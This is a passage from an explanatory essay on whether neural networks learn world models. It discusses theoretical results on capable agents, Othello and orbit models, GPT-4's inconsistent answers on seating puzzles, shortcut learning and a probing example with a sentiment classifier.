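*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of the requirements. It studies agents that act over many steps and requires them to do well only on average over a set of tasks. In fully observed environments, low average regret makes it possible to recover roughly how actions change the environment, but not, in general, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. When the agent sees only part of the environment, its memory must still separate the histories that matter for the tasks. An agent doesn't need an accurate model for tasks that require planning only one step ahead, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Nayebi adds that no such theorem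 can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. This is consistent with the Othello models that confused different boards with the same legal moves.

### Structure and shortcuts in the same network

A model can be statistical and also understand something, because "statistical" describes where it gets its information and "understanding" describes something about what it has learned. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people can infer a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity caused the movement. Human concepts similarly shape the texts that people write, so a model might infer those concepts from the texts. This kind of inference isn't automatic. The model trained on orbits learned no usable law of gravity, even though gravity shaped all of its training data.

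A model can also learn real structure and still rely on shortcuts. The models that Chan and colleagues trained to compare countries learned many of the correct answers but never entirely lost their preference for familiar names. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two incomplete sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, its answers about what could follow from each set matched in only 21 percent of cases. Newer models may be more consistent, but GPT-4's results show that a correct answer need not come from a coherent model of the puzzle.

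*Map Users and Mapmakers* argues that calling a representation a "world model" doesn't by itself show that a network understands the world. If "understanding" just means using such a representation within a particular domain, then the Othello network understands Othello, but claiming that it understands in any stronger sense requires further evidence.

The same kind of evidence could be collected for a sentiment classifier. Suppose a passenger writes, "Great, as always. My suitcase is in Oslo and I'm not", and a probe can detect from the classifier's activations that the suitcase is missing. If altering those activations changes the prediction from negative to positive, the classifier uses a fact about the situation. It also uses a shortcut if adding the airline's app line to the same review has the same effect.
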